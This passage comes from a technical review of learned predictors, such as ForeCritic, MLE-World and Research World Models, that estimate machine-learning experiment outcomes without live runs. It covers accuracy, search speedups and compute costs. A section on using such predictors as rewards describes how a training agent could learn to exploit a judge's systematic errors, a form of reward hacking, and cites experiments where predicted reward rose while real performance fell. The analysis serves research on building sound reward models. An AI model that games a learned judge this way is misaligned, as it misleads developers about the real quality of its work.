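Lee and colleagues also argue that choosing directly is better in principle than simulating a run and then judging the simulation. Before a run, a selector has the task description, the data report and the code. The outcome also depends on things that this information doesn't include, such as the random seed and patterns in the hidden test data, so each program has some probability of winning. The best possible selector chooses the program with the higher probability.

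A simulator produces its log from the same task and code used for direct prediction. Any random choices it adds are unrelated to the seed or the test data in the live run. The predicted log therefore contains no new evidence about which program will score higher, and a choice based on it can at best equal the best direct prediction.

In symbols, let $\eta_k$ be the probability that program $k$ wins, given the inputs, and let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the simulator's predictions lead the agent to choose it. The agent's chance of being right is

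$$\sum_k \pi_k\,\eta_k \le \max_k \eta_k.$$

Suppose program A has a 70% chance of beating program B. Always choosing A is right 70% of the time. If the simulated logs favour A in 80% of attempts and B in 20%, choosing by the logs is right in 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of cases. Better simulation can raise this to 70% but no higher. An agent could exceed 70% by training both programs briefly on a sample of the data, but that would be a live run.

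Predicting a whole log can also teach a model the wrong thing. In an example by Lee and colleagues, each run produces eleven bits. The first is the reward, and the other ten record unrelated details.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the reward bit is 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Probability that each other bit is 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Single rate fitted to all eleven bits | 0.16 | 0.85 |
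| Single rate fitted to the reward bit alone | 0.8 | 0.3 |

The model in this example must use one rate for all of a program's bits. The rate that best fits the whole log is the average, which is (0.8 + 10 × 0.1)/11 = 0.16 for program 1 and (0.3 + 10 × 0.9)/11 = 0.85 for program 2. The model therefore predicts a higher reward for program 2 and selects it every time, which lowers the expected reward from 0.8 to 0.3. Fitting the same model to the reward bit alone leads it to select program 1. Real training logs are similar, with a few words giving the score and many more reporting progress.

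The example proves that the failure is possible, but the example depends on the restriction to a single rate. A language model can predict the progress messages and the score separately, so it doesn't have to make this mistake. A small model that uses most of its capacity to predict progress messages could still make a milder version of the mistake.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares the best possible selectors. Real models are finite and may fail to find the best choice even when the inputs contain enough information. Writing out a prediction can then help a model use what it has read, which may be why DeepSeek did better on the corpus when it reasoned. But reasoning made almost no difference to Qwen3.5-9B, an untrained judge of about ForeCritic's size, which scored 52.8% without it and 53.1% with it.

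ForeCritic's lead over these judges doesn't settle which training target is better, because ForeCritic had trained on results from the corpus and the judges hadn't. A fair test would train two models of equal size on the same live runs, one to name the winner and one to predict the whole output, as MLE-World does. Lee and colleagues say they would have liked to compare training signals at matched scale.

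The theorem also covers only the choice between existing programs, but an agent in training needs observations too. If its program runs out of memory, the agent can use a plausible error message to practise fixing the problem, but it can't learn what went wrong from a 20% chance of winning. Predicted text can therefore be useful for practice even if it adds no evidence about which program is better.

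### Faster searches, and the harm from a weak selector

Lee and colleagues used ForeCritic in AIDE, ForeAgent, and ML-Master, another agent that searches a tree of programs. In AIDE and ML-Master, ForeCritic's probabilities replaced the measured scores throughout the search, and only the final program got a live run, with up to two repairs if it failed. In ForeAgent, ForeCritic replaced the language model that compared candidates. For comparison, they tried Jev, a general-purpose selector that was right on 56% of the corpus pairs.

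| Agent | Original score | With Jev | With ForeCritic | Original time | With Jev | With ForeCritic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 0.600 | 0.499 | 0.599 | 53 min | 12 min | 12 min |
| ML-Master | 0.616 | 0.484 | 0.609 | 62 min | 14 min | 8 min |
| ForeAgent | 0.527 | 0.472 | 0.607 | 69 min | 35 min | 15 min |

With ForeCritic, the agents finished 4.4 to 7.5 times faster. AIDE and ML-Master kept almost the same average score, and ForeAgent's score rose. Jev made AIDE just as fast, because the time savings come from skipping live runs, which any selector allows. But all three agents scored lower with Jev, even though it does better than guessing. In AIDE and ML-Master, Jev replaced measured scores, so it should be compared with those instead. An error could lead the agent to keep building on a bad program, with no live result to correct it.

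The scores average different metrics across ten MLE-Dojo tasks, with one run per task. On three of the tasks, a lower number is better, so an improvement there lowers the average. The results for Jev are therefore reasonable evidence that weak selectors do harm, but they don't show how much.

Accuracy matters even more when an agent tries to compensate for a weak selector by writing more candidates. In an idealised model, the true qualities and the selector's scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, and pairwise accuracy is

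$$p = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}.$$

An accuracy of 61.5% corresponds to a correlation of 0.35, and an accuracy of 79.4% to a correlation of 0.80. Under these assumptions, Lee and colleagues calculate that the less accurate selector would have to choose from 907 candidates to do as well, on average, as the more accurate selector does choosing from eight.

### What a 20% error rate would mean for training

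All of these results come from search, with a fixed language model writing the programs. Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues trained an agent on the predictions. Zheng and colleagues leave using their predictor as a reward model to future work.

Suppose that developers did use ForeCritic for this, and gave a program a reward of 1 if ForeCritic expected it to beat a reference program and 0 otherwise. If 20% of the judgments were wrong at random, programs that really beat the reference would earn 0.8 on average and the others 0.2. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that learning under GRPO then depends on

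$$J = \text{true-positive rate} - \text{false-positive rate},$$

which here is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In their model, the agent keeps improving as long as $J$ is above zero, and random errors only slow it down. If half of the rollouts are good, for example, the average advantages shrink from +1 and −1 to +0.6 and −0.6. Below zero, training makes the agent worse. With equal errors in both directions, DeepSeek's 38.7% accuracy on the forest task would give a $J$ of about −0.23.

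Experiments on ordinary programming problems support the milder part of this conclusion. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model while randomly reversing the test results of whole groups of rollouts. With 20% of groups reversed, the final score stayed within one percentage point of normal training, although given the uncertainty the loss could be as large as 2.9 points. Reversing the results of individual rollouts seemed to do more harm, even at 10%.

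ForeCritic's errors are unlikely to be random, because it gives the same answer every time it reads the same pair. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that an agent can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. Suppose that ForeCritic overrates programs that combine several large networks, even on small datasets where they do badly. Out of ten rollouts, four are good, four are ordinary failures and two are bad programs of this kind. ForeCritic judges the first eight correctly and gives the last two a reward of 1, so its error rate is again 20%.

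The six rewarded rollouts each have an advantage of +0.82, and the four failures each have −1.22. Training therefore makes the overrated programs more common along with the good ones. If both grow at the same rate, the ordinary failures eventually disappear, and a third of the agent's programs are bad ones that ForeCritic overrates. Every rollout then gets a reward of 1, so all advantages are zero and the agent stops improving. ForeCritic's error rate has risen from 20% to 33%, although ForeCritic hasn't changed. If ForeCritic gave the overrated programs a higher reward than the good ones, the agent could end up writing only overrated programs.

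*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments on arithmetic. Consistently rewarding certain wrong answers made training level off early or collapse, while consistently rejecting certain right answers had about the same effect as random noise.

Plesner and colleagues tested a setup closer to ForeCritic's. Instead of running unit tests during training, they used a language model to predict whether the code would pass. They still ran the real tests to evaluate the agent. Training on real tests raised the agent's score from 0.487 to a peak of 0.900, and training on a 30-billion-parameter model's predictions raised it to 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter predictor, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, while the predicted reward kept rising. This pattern is consistent with the agent exploiting the predictor but doesn't prove it,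 and each result comes from a single training run.

Rewarding an agent for winning also ignores the margin of victory. Lee and colleagues compare a program that always scores 0.60 with one that scores 0.61 with probability 0.51 and 0 otherwise. The second averages only 0.31, but an agent rewarded for winning would learn to prefer it because it wins more often. Crashes are another problem. ForeCritic's training pairs include only programs that ran, so it has never learned to recognise ones that crash.

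A confidence gate would remove many of the errors. If developers accepted ForeCritic's judgment only at a probability of 0.9 or more and ran the other programs live, they could avoid running the programs in 38% of the corpus pairs. Wrong predictions accepted this way would make up less than 2% of all judgments. But ForeCritic makes these errors confidently, so if the agent learned to produce more programs that trigger them, developers would still accept the wrong predictions. To detect this, they would also have to run some of the high-confidence pairs live.

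## Predicting a program's whole output: MLE-World

ForeCritic can identify the program that will probably win, but an agent whose program is about to crash needs to know what is wrong with it. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulator that predicts everything a program would print, including its error messages. The project follows a position paper by one of its members, *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (Yang, 2026), which argued that the cost of executing actions holds agents back in fields such as machine-learning engineering, and that a predictive model should stand in for the world. *MLE-World* used its simulator only to guide a search, whereas *DSWorld* (2026) trained an agent on another simulator's predictions.

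### From a program to a predicted log

The training data came from AIDE, the tree search over programs. Ko and colleagues ran it with five language models of 4 to 122 billion parameters and logged 757,186 executions. After removing repeats, unclear results and other tasks, they had 497,056 training examples from 17 tasks in the easier part of MLE-bench. Of these programs, 40.7% ran to the end without an error, 52.3% crashed and 7.0% timed out. They kept the failures because predictions are most useful to a search when a program may be broken.

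They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on the logs. The model receives the program, the installed packages with their versions, a summary of the data files and the time limit. It predicts four fields in a fixed order: the exception type (Python's name for the kind of error, or "none"), the terminal output, the validation score and whether the program writes a submission file.

In an invented example, a program predicts New York taxi fares, which is one of the 17 tasks. It cleans the training data with a function that drops trips with negative fares, trains for ten minutes, prints a validation error of 3.60 dollars, and then calls the same function on the test data. The test file has no fare column, because competitors must predict the fare, so the program crashes. The data summary lists the columns of both files, so the simulator could predict the crash.

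| Field | MLE-World's prediction |
|---|---|
| Exception type | KeyError (a missing column or key), with probability 0.81 |
| Terminal output | A validation error of 3.41, then an error trace naming the missing fare column |
| Validation score | None, because the program crashes |
| Submission written | No |

The agent can now repair the function without having waited ten minutes for the crash.

### Accuracy on new programs

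Ko and colleagues tested MLE-World on 1,700 held-out programs, 100 per task, none of them a detected near-duplicate of a training program. A prompted language model judged whether each predicted output matched the real one. If the program crashed, the predicted and real errors had to call for the same repair, so a prediction that named the wrong column would not match. If it ran without crashing, the predicted main score could differ from the real one by up to 15%. The judge agreed with human labels in 96.7% of 120 test cases.

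The comparisons included two much larger prompted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, and three baselines that drew on the training logs. The first baseline returned the record of the most similar program for the same task, and the second returned the record of the program that the agent had just edited. The third gave the most common exception type and the median score for the task and the stage of the search.

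| Method | Output matches | Exception type correct | Score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 17.8% | 27.5% | 16.3% |
| Record of the most similar program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Record of the edited program | 22.3% | 34.2% | 48.8% |
| Task's most common answer | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

The prompted models saw no examples from the logs, so they could not know what scores are usual on a task, which accounts for much of their disadvantage. DeepSeek predicted 18.6% of scores to within 5%, whereas always predicting the median got 55.2% right without reading the program. The median is therefore the better baseline for MLE-World, whose 78.1% closes about half of the gap between 55.2% and a perfect result.

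A tolerance of 5% is also wide for a competition. Ko and colleagues note that on one text task, an accuracy of 0.964 beats only 6% of the leaderboard, while 0.990 beats 47%. The two scores differ by less than 3%, so a prediction could count as correct even if it gave a poor program the score of a decent one.

### What the copied records show about replaying a log

These baselines measure the weakness of replaying a log. Even with half a million records to choose from, returning the nearest one gives the agent the right output only 28.0% of the time. It does better on scores, at 55.6%, but this is practically the same as the median, so finding similar code adds almost nothing to knowing which task the program is for.

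The median would be useless as a reward under GRPO despite being right more than half the time, because every final program would get the same score.

How well copying the nearest record works also depends on what the agent was trying to do. When the agent was improving a working program, the nearest record matched the real output in 44.3% of cases, since many small changes leave the result about the same. When it was fixing a bug, the match rate was only 16.8%, because a repair is meant to change the outcome and the most similar program in the log is often the broken one. MLE-World matched the real output in 83.2% of cases for improvements and 72.3% for bug fixes.

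About a fifth of the 757,186 logged executions ran a program that was identical, apart from comments and spacing, to an earlier one with the same outcome. Developers could return those results from the log and use a simulator only for new programs. The held-out test excludes these repeats, so it understates how useful a log can be for agents that often write the same program. The time saved might still be small if most repeats are quick crashes.

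### Time-outs and unfamiliar tasks

MLE-World does best when the answer is visible in the code. It identified every syntax error, although these made up only 8.2% of the crashes in training. It matched the output of 86.8% of clean runs and 76.0% of crashes, but only 46.1% of runs that timed out. To predict a time-out, the model has to estimate speed from the size of the network, the number of epochs and the amount of data. Its speed estimates also depend on the machines that produced the logs, because the input doesn't describe the hardware.

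In eight-hour searches with plain AIDE, time-outs made up 2.8% of the runs but used half of the execution time, 3.33 of 6.65 hours. If MLE-World fails to predict a time-out, the search still spends the full time on that run.

Accuracy also falls on tasks absent from training. Ko and colleagues tested 300 programs from three such tasks, two involving medical images and one involving 3D object detection. MLE-World matched 53.3% of outputs, compared with 42.1% for DeepSeek, though DeepSeek did slightly better on the exception type. Most of these programs failed, so the result mainly concerns errors that look alike across tasks, such as a wrong import or a mismatched image size. It is weak evidence of how well the model would predict a successful training run on a new problem. Of the scores that could be checked, 44.7% were within 5%, with a standard error of 7.3 points.

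### When to run the program anyway

The search with MLE-World can use a confidence gate, as ForeAgent does. The exception type is a single token, so the model assigns a probability to each of 82 possible outcomes, including "none", at its first step. The highest probability, $p_{\max}$, is the confidence score. If this score falls below a threshold, the search runs the program live.

$p_{\max}$ measures confidence in the kind of error, not in the score. But on the held-out programs, the predicted scores and outputs also matched the real ones more often when $p_{\max}$ was higher. Language models' confidence is not always a reliable guide to their accuracy. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) asked prompted models to predict the results of experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Even when the models reported very high confidence, they were right only about 20% of the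 time.

The gate has separate thresholds for predicted successes and failures because their live runs take very different amounts of time. Programs predicted to succeed ran for a median of 115 seconds. Those predicted to fail usually crashed within about 3 seconds, so running them takes little time and returns the exact error message. The threshold is 0.50 for successes and either 0.56 or 0.83 for failures, depending on the search method. The search never runs a program that MLE-World predicts will time out, so a wrong prediction can permanently exclude a slow but good program.

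With the lower failure threshold, the search would accept the predicted crash of the taxi program, since 0.81 is above 0.56. Suppose the agent then fixes the function, and MLE-World predicts a clean run with probability 0.74 and a validation error of 3.38. If the best measured error so far is 3.50, the search runs the program even though 0.74 is above the threshold. The search runs any program whose predicted score would be a new best, because the final submission has to be the program with the best measured score.

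This rule also protects the search from overestimates. If MLE-World badly overrates a program, that program will probably set a new predicted best, and the live run will expose the mistake. No similar check corrects underestimates made with high confidence.

The rule matters a lot because a threshold of 0.50 is very permissive. On the held-out programs, it would skip 99.6% of the running time of predicted successes, with a wrong score or outcome in 17.8% of the skipped runs. A threshold of 0.90 would skip 67.7% of that time, with errors in 15.5% of the skipped runs. Ko and colleagues chose the lower value after three-hour searches with one random seed per setting. Those searches were noisy, and one method scored 37, 21 and 47 under three successive pairs of thresholds.

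### Results in a search

In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-9B wrote the programs. At each step, MLE-World predicted the outputs of four candidates, and the search kept one program by one of five methods:

- *Best-of-N* takes the candidate with the best predicted score.
- *Sequential* writes the candidates one after another, revising each in light of the previous one's predicted output, and then takes the best.
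- *Pairwise* extends the comparison that Zheng and colleagues built into ForeAgent by also showing the judge the predicted outputs.
- *Fusion* has the language model combine the four candidates into a new program.
- *UCB* adds a bonus for uncertainty to the predicted score.

UCB picks the program $s$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat m(s) - m_{\text{ref}}}{|m_{\text{ref}}|} + \beta\,(1 - p_{\max}(s)),$$

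where $\hat m(s)$ is the predicted score, $m_{\text{ref}}$ is the best measured score so far and $\beta$ is 0.5. (For scores where lower is better, the sign of the first term changes.) If the best measured score is 0.90, a program with a predicted 0.92 and confidence of 0.95 gets 0.022 + 0.025 = 0.047. One with a predicted 0.91 and confidence of 0.85 gets 0.011 + 0.075 = 0.086 and wins. A drop of 0.1 in confidence thus counts for as much as a 5% better score, so among similar candidates UCB tends to pick the one that MLE-World is least sure about.

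Each method had 12 hours per trial and three trials on each of the 17 tasks. The percentile is the share of leaderboard entries that the final submission beat, and the ± figures are standard errors. The hours include only live execution.

| Method | Percentile, no gate | Gain over AIDE | Percentile with gate | Change due to gate | Hours, no gate | Hours with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE alone | 45.4 ± 4.8 | – | – | – | 9.94 | – |
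| Sequential | 51.3 ± 5.7 | +5.9 ± 4.1 | 55.4 | +4.1 ± 6.4 | 8.29 | 5.68 |
| Pairwise | 47.1 ± 2.8 | +1.7 ± 2.5 | 48.3 | +1.2 ± 4.1 | 7.84 | 5.14 |
| Fusion | 47.5 ± 3.3 | +2.1 ± 3.1 | 52.1 | +4.7 ± 1.3 | 7.93 | 4.77 |
| Best-of-N | 50.2 ± 1.8 | +4.8 ± 3.3 | 52.9 | +2.7 ± 2.1 | 8.87 | 5.98 |
| UCB | 52.1 ± 0.8 | +6.7 ± 2.5 | 51.1 | −0.9 ± 2.4 | 8.90 | 6.22 |

All five methods beat plain AIDE on average, but without the gate only UCB's lead is more than twice its standard error. The largest gain Ko and colleagues report is 22.1%, for Sequential with the gate. It is the best of ten settings, and Sequential's results varied widely.

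The effect on execution time is clearer. The gate cut it by 30% to 40%, and no method's score fell by more than a point. The trials still lasted 12 hours, so less GPU time went to execution and more time was left for writing and screening programs.

A stronger agent might gain less from a simulator. In the eight-hour searches, 83.8% of the programs that plain AIDE ran crashed, so a simulator could prevent many wasted runs.

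Ko and colleagues also tested whether the confidence score works better than skipping runs at random. They compared two versions of Best-of-N in eight-hour searches. Both always ran programs predicted to set a new best score and never ran programs predicted to time out. For the other programs, one version used the confidence gate and the other ran each program with a probability of one half. The version with the confidence gate used 4.49 hours of execution and reached a final percentile of 47.2, while the version with random skipping used 5.54 hours and reached 47.4.

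Ko and colleagues take the 19% saving as a sign that the gate picks the right runs to skip. But a gate with such permissive thresholds would probably skip more than half of the optional runs, which would save time even if the confidence score carried no information. A random gate that skipped the same share of runs would be a better control. The equal percentiles also suggest that the search can skip many live runs, no matter which ones, as long as it checks new best scores.

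### Why predict the text?

Predicting the whole output seems like an indirect way to choose between programs. Lee and colleagues proved that choosing based on a prediction made from the same inputs can't beat the best direct choice. They also cite a web-browsing agent that did worse with predictions of the full next page than with no predictions.

The reason to predict text is that an agent needs the error message when debugging. Training on the whole log also seems to make the predicted scores only slightly less accurate. In a smaller experiment, Ko and colleagues trained one model to predict all four fields and another to predict only the score and the submission. Where both gave a score, the full model was within 10% in 89.0% of cases and the reduced model in 90.0%. But the full model gave a score for 89.5% of the programs that had one, and the reduced model for only 77.0%.

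Ko and colleagues tested the value of the predicted text directly. They took about 150 moments from recorded searches and had each method write one program from the same starting point. The figures are average percentiles, with invalid submissions counted as zero.

| Method | No output shown | Predicted output | Real output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 13.0 | 15.6 | 14.6 |
| Sequential | 10.4 | 15.3 | 15.0 |
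| Fusion | 14.0 | 20.6 | 20.4 |

Only Fusion's gain, 6.6 ± 2.9 points, is more than twice its standard error. Real output did no better than predicted output in any of the three, but the uncertainty is large enough that a difference of several points could have gone undetected. Errors could also add up over a long search.

In another condition of the Sequential experiment, the agent saw the predicted exception type, score and submission flag but not the predicted text. It reached 12.3, so the text itself added about 3.0 points, with a standard error of 2.5. This is the most direct evidence for predicting text, but it is weak because the gain is only slightly larger than its standard error.

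The same starting points show what MLE-World contributes to choosing. Here each rule picks one of four finished candidates.

| Rule | Percentile | Valid submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Pick at random | 10.9 | 26.1% |
| Pick at random from those predicted to work | 16.4 | 41.9% |
| Pick the best predicted score among them | 17.1 | 42.5% |
| Run all four and pick the best measured score | 19.8 | 47.1% |

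When MLE-World predicted that none of the four would work, the second and third rules chose the one most likely to run without an error. Most of the benefit comes from avoiding broken programs. Ranking the rest by predicted score adds only 0.7 ± 0.8 points, as one might expect when prediction errors of 5% are common and good programs differ by less. ForeCritic is better at ranking working programs than at detecting broken ones, since it learned only from programs that ran. Developers could use MLE-World to remove or repair broken candidates and a direct selector to choose among the others, though Ko and colleagues did not test that combination.

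### What the logs cost

MLE-World takes little compute to use. Its typical prediction is 160 tokens long, compared with about 12,000 for DeepSeek, including its reasoning. But building MLE-World required running three-quarters of a million programs.

The number of searches needed to repay them is

$$K = \frac{L\,h + T}{s},$$

where $L$ is the number of logged executions, $h$ the average hours per execution, $T$ the GPU-hours for training the simulator and $s$ the execution hours saved per search. Assume that the logged programs took as long as those in the eight-hour AIDE searches, which ran 144.9 programs in 6.65 hours, or about 2.75 minutes each, and that each used one GPU. The logs then represent about 34,750 GPU-hours. Training took 42.7 hours on eight GPUs, or 342 GPU-hours. Sequential with the gate used 4.26 fewer hours of execution per trial than plain AIDE.

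The same calculation applies to reinforcement learning. The hypothetical update at the start of this reference involved 5,120 experiments, which would take 235 GPU-hours at 2.75 minutes each. The last column assumes that the simulator replaces all of these experiments.

| What has to be repaid | GPU-hours | 12-hour searches | Training updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs and training | 35,100 | 8,200 | 149 |
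| Training only | 342 | 80 | 2 |

Collecting logs just to speed up searches on these 17 tasks would make little sense, since it would take more than 480 searches per task to save as much compute as the collection used. For a developer who already has the logs from other work, about five searches per task save as much compute as training the predictor used. Reinforcement learning makes up for the compute used to collect the logs sooner, after 149 updates, because each update requires so many experiments. If a tenth of those experiments still ran live, it would take 166 updates. These estimates exclude the GPU time for making predictions and writing extra candidates, as well as any benefit from better results.

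They also assume that the simulator stays as accurate as it was on the held-out programs, which came from the same five agents as its training data. Keeping it accurate for an agent that changes during training would require new live runs, as would adding new tasks. MLE-World had an average of about 29,000 training programs per task. At 2.75 minutes each, running that many for one more task would take about 1,340 GPU-hours.

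## Predicting changes to language-model training: Research World Models and Research Preference Models

MLE-World learned from hundreds of thousands of short runs. AI laboratories can't collect that many records of changes to language-model training, because a single experiment can occupy a GPU for days. A predictor for these experiments has to learn from published papers or from a few hundred of a laboratory's own runs.

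### Which of two published ideas wins

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test built from conference papers. Each question gives a research goal, such as getting a language model to ignore its safety training, and describes two methods. The predictor must name the method that won on more benchmarks. Both methods come from the same paper's results, because separate papers may use different settings. Each of the 1,585 test pairs includes a method published after June 1, 2024, when the training data of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ends.

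Prompted models of the time did about as well as guessing. GPT-4.1 got 51.9% right even with a tool that searched earlier papers. After Wen and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 older pairs, it reached 77.0%. The same training raised the older GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%.

The scoring makes the prompted models look slightly worse than they were. Each model was given every pair twice, once in each order, and got credit only if it picked the winner both times. Random guessing would score 25% if the model guessed separately each time, and 50% if it kept the same guess for both orders. If a model chose different winners in the two orders for a quarter of the pairs and still scored 51.9%, it was right on 69% of the remaining pairs.

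A paper's own method usually beats the older methods in its tables, so a predictor could do well by always choosing the newer idea. The fine-tuned model's accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Wen and colleagues also had a language model propose 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring ideas with more mathematics. On average, accuracy was 81.3% on pairs where the shortcut gave the right answer and 68.5% where it gave the wrong one. Such shortcuts may therefore explain some of the model's accuracy, but probably not most of it.

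The comparisons that matter most for new research include few pairs. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right on 29 and a majority vote of five specialists was right on 22. Wen and colleagues also obtained 35 unpublished ideas that other researchers had implemented, spending an average of 103 hours on each. Excluding ties left 33 pairs of a new idea and its baseline. The system was right on 21 of them (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

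Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, showed that a small model can learn the task too. They collected 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards for language processing and fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model, which scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. It had no such lead on pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, where it scored 45.7% and GPT-5 scored 46.0%, both under the strict two-order scoring.

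Both papers suggest using such predictors as reward models for agents that propose research ideas. Neither tests this, and Mule and colleagues acknowledge that they have too few experiments to say how effective their model would be even at shortlisting ideas.

Prompted models have become better at predicting experiment results since 2025. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) showed five recent models 269 changes to Kaggle programs and asked for the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time, and its predictions had an $R^2$ of 0.49 with the real changes. For large changes, it predicted about 60% of the actual size. The direction was easier to predict than it would be in a real search, because half of the proposals were meant to lower the score, whereas an agent has to choose among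 changes that are all meant to help. *TasteVal* (2026) also asked models to predict the validation scores of experiments. The best model's error was halfway between the error from repeating the last score and the error that no predictor could avoid.

### Putting a laboratory's records in the prompt

A laboratory usually wants to know whether a particular change would improve its own training recipe, which ranking published methods doesn't directly answer. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, an Amazon-led study, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether such changes would help. They call a model used this way a *Research World Model*. Unlike MLE-World, it predicts a single number rather than program output.

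The dataset contains 2,653 experiments from nine *environments*. The experiments took 171,862 hours on H100 GPUs, or about 65 hours each. An environment fixes a starting recipe, the data, the compute budget and the evaluation. Six involve training small language models from scratch. The other three involve teaching a model mathematics by distillation, improving a model's coding by reinforcement learning, and making a finished model generate text faster.

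Each record contains the environment, the change as code or settings, and the measured gain over the starting recipe. In most of the environments that train from scratch, the gain is the reduction in *bits per byte*, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The predictor, Claude Opus 5, reads the records and a new change in its prompt, then estimates the gain from that change. Its weights stay fixed, so a laboratory can add a result to the records as soon as an experiment finishes.

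Wang and colleagues first tested records from the same environment. For comparison, they used a nearest-neighbour method that returns the median gain of the most similar past changes. The last three columns give the Spearman correlation between predicted and measured gains.

| Environment | Records in the prompt | Changes tested | Claude, no records | Nearest neighbours | Claude with records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
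| Training OLMo3-100M | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Training a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Distillation for mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Generation speed | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

The records raised Claude's average correlation from 0.506 to 0.774. They also helped more than using a better model or reasoning for longer. On OLMo3-100M, Wang and colleagues tried 13 language models, and the weakest one with records (0.64) did better than the strongest one without them (0.62). Without records, raising Claude's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting improved its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while adding records at the lowest setting raised it to 0.89.

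Even with records, Claude's average error on OLMo3-100M was 0.020 bits per byte. Rerunning the starting recipe with different random seeds gives a standard deviation of about 0.005, so most of the error is not seed noise.

### When records from one recipe mislead in another

A laboratory starting on a new model has no experiment records for it. Wang and colleagues therefore tested whether Claude could use 244 records from four environments to predict the effects of 71 changes in a fifth. All five environments involve training ordinary language models of 100 to 190 million parameters from scratch. LLMConfig-Gym had tested transfer from smaller experiments to larger ones, whereas this test covers transfer between different training recipes at similar model sizes.

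Claude's average correlation rose from 0.628 without records to 0.729 with them. Claude did better with records in all five environments, but in two of them the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero. The nearest-neighbour method scored 0.36, well below Claude without records.

The nearest-neighbour method made one of its mistakes on a variant of Muon, an optimizer (the rule that turns the gradients at each training step into changes to the weights). The variant was to be tried on a small model called Nanochat. Similar changes had mostly helped in the other environments, so the method predicted an improvement of 0.018 bits per byte. In the live run, the result was 0.036 bits per byte worse. Claude, without any records, predicted that it would be 0.035 worse.

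Nanochat's starting recipe already used Muon. A gain measures the difference between two recipes,

$$g(\text{change}) = L(\text{starting recipe}) - L(\text{starting recipe with the change}),$$

where $L$ is the result in bits per byte, so it depends on the starting recipe as much as on the change. Suppose that one recipe uses an older optimizer and scores 1.000, and that switching to Muon lowers this to 0.982. The record shows a gain of 0.018. A second recipe already uses a well-tuned Muon and scores 0.970. Replacing it with a variant that scores 1.006 gives a loss of 0.036, even though both records describe a change to Muon.

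The effect of a change also depends on the starting recipe when the recipe doesn't already include that change. Doubling the learning rate helps if the old rate was too low and hurts if it was already at its best value. A predictor that compares only the changes can't distinguish these cases. A language model can also read the two recipes and take into account what the change would replace. On Nanochat, Claude's correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.71 when it was given the other environments' records, while the nearest-neighbour method scored −0.17, slightly worse than guessing.

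### Choosing 3 of 16

A research agent mostly needs to find a few good experiments. Wang and colleagues divided the tested changes into groups of 16, let each method choose three, and measured how far the best of the three fell short of the best in the group. If the best change in a group improves the result by 0.020 bits per byte and the best of the three improves it by 0.017, the shortfall is 0.003.

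| How the three were chosen | OLMo3-100M, records from the same environment | Average of five environments, records from the other four |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0132 | 0.0111 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0018 | 0.0046 |
| Claude, no records | 0.0028 | 0.0025 |
| Claude with records | 0.0007 | 0.0012 |

Records from other environments cut Claude's average shortfall by 52.2%. Across the five environments in the earlier table, records from the same environment cut it by an average of 58.2%.

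These percentages make the benefit look larger than it is. Without any records, Claude had already removed more than three-quarters of the shortfall left by random choice. Records from other environments removed a further 0.0013 bits per byte on average, about a quarter of the variation between seeds and too little to detect reliably by comparing one run of each recipe. Some of the measured winner's lead in a group of 16 may also come from a lucky seed.

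Wang and colleagues estimate that the predictions needed to score 16 changes cost about $6.30, compared with $127 for a typical experiment. Even without records, choosing three experiments by these scores is a much better use of money than choosing them at random.

### Eight rounds of selection

Wang and colleagues then tested whether better choices add up over time. In each of eight rounds on OLMo3-100M, 16 new changes became available and the predictor selected three. It saw their measured gains before the next round. Its final result was the largest gain among the 24 changes it selected.

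Averaged over five repetitions, starting with 244 records from the same environment made the final gain 15.8% larger than starting with none, and starting with 244 records from the other environments made it 11.6% larger. The version that started with none had accumulated 21 results of its own by the last round.

This differs from a real research project in two ways. The predictor chose from a fixed pool of 231 changes that Wang and colleagues had already run, so the results could be looked up and nobody had to invent or implement anything. The starting recipe also stayed fixed, so the predictor never had to deal with outdated records. A human researcher who finds a better optimizer adopts it and tests the next idea on the improved recipe. As the Muon example shows, adopting it can reverse the value of other changes, which would make some of the old records misleading.

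All eight rounds also used a single model with 100 million parameters. Wang and colleagues did not test whether records from models of this size help predict the effects of changes to models a hundred times larger, where laboratories most want to avoid running experiments.

### Research Preference Models and pilot experiments

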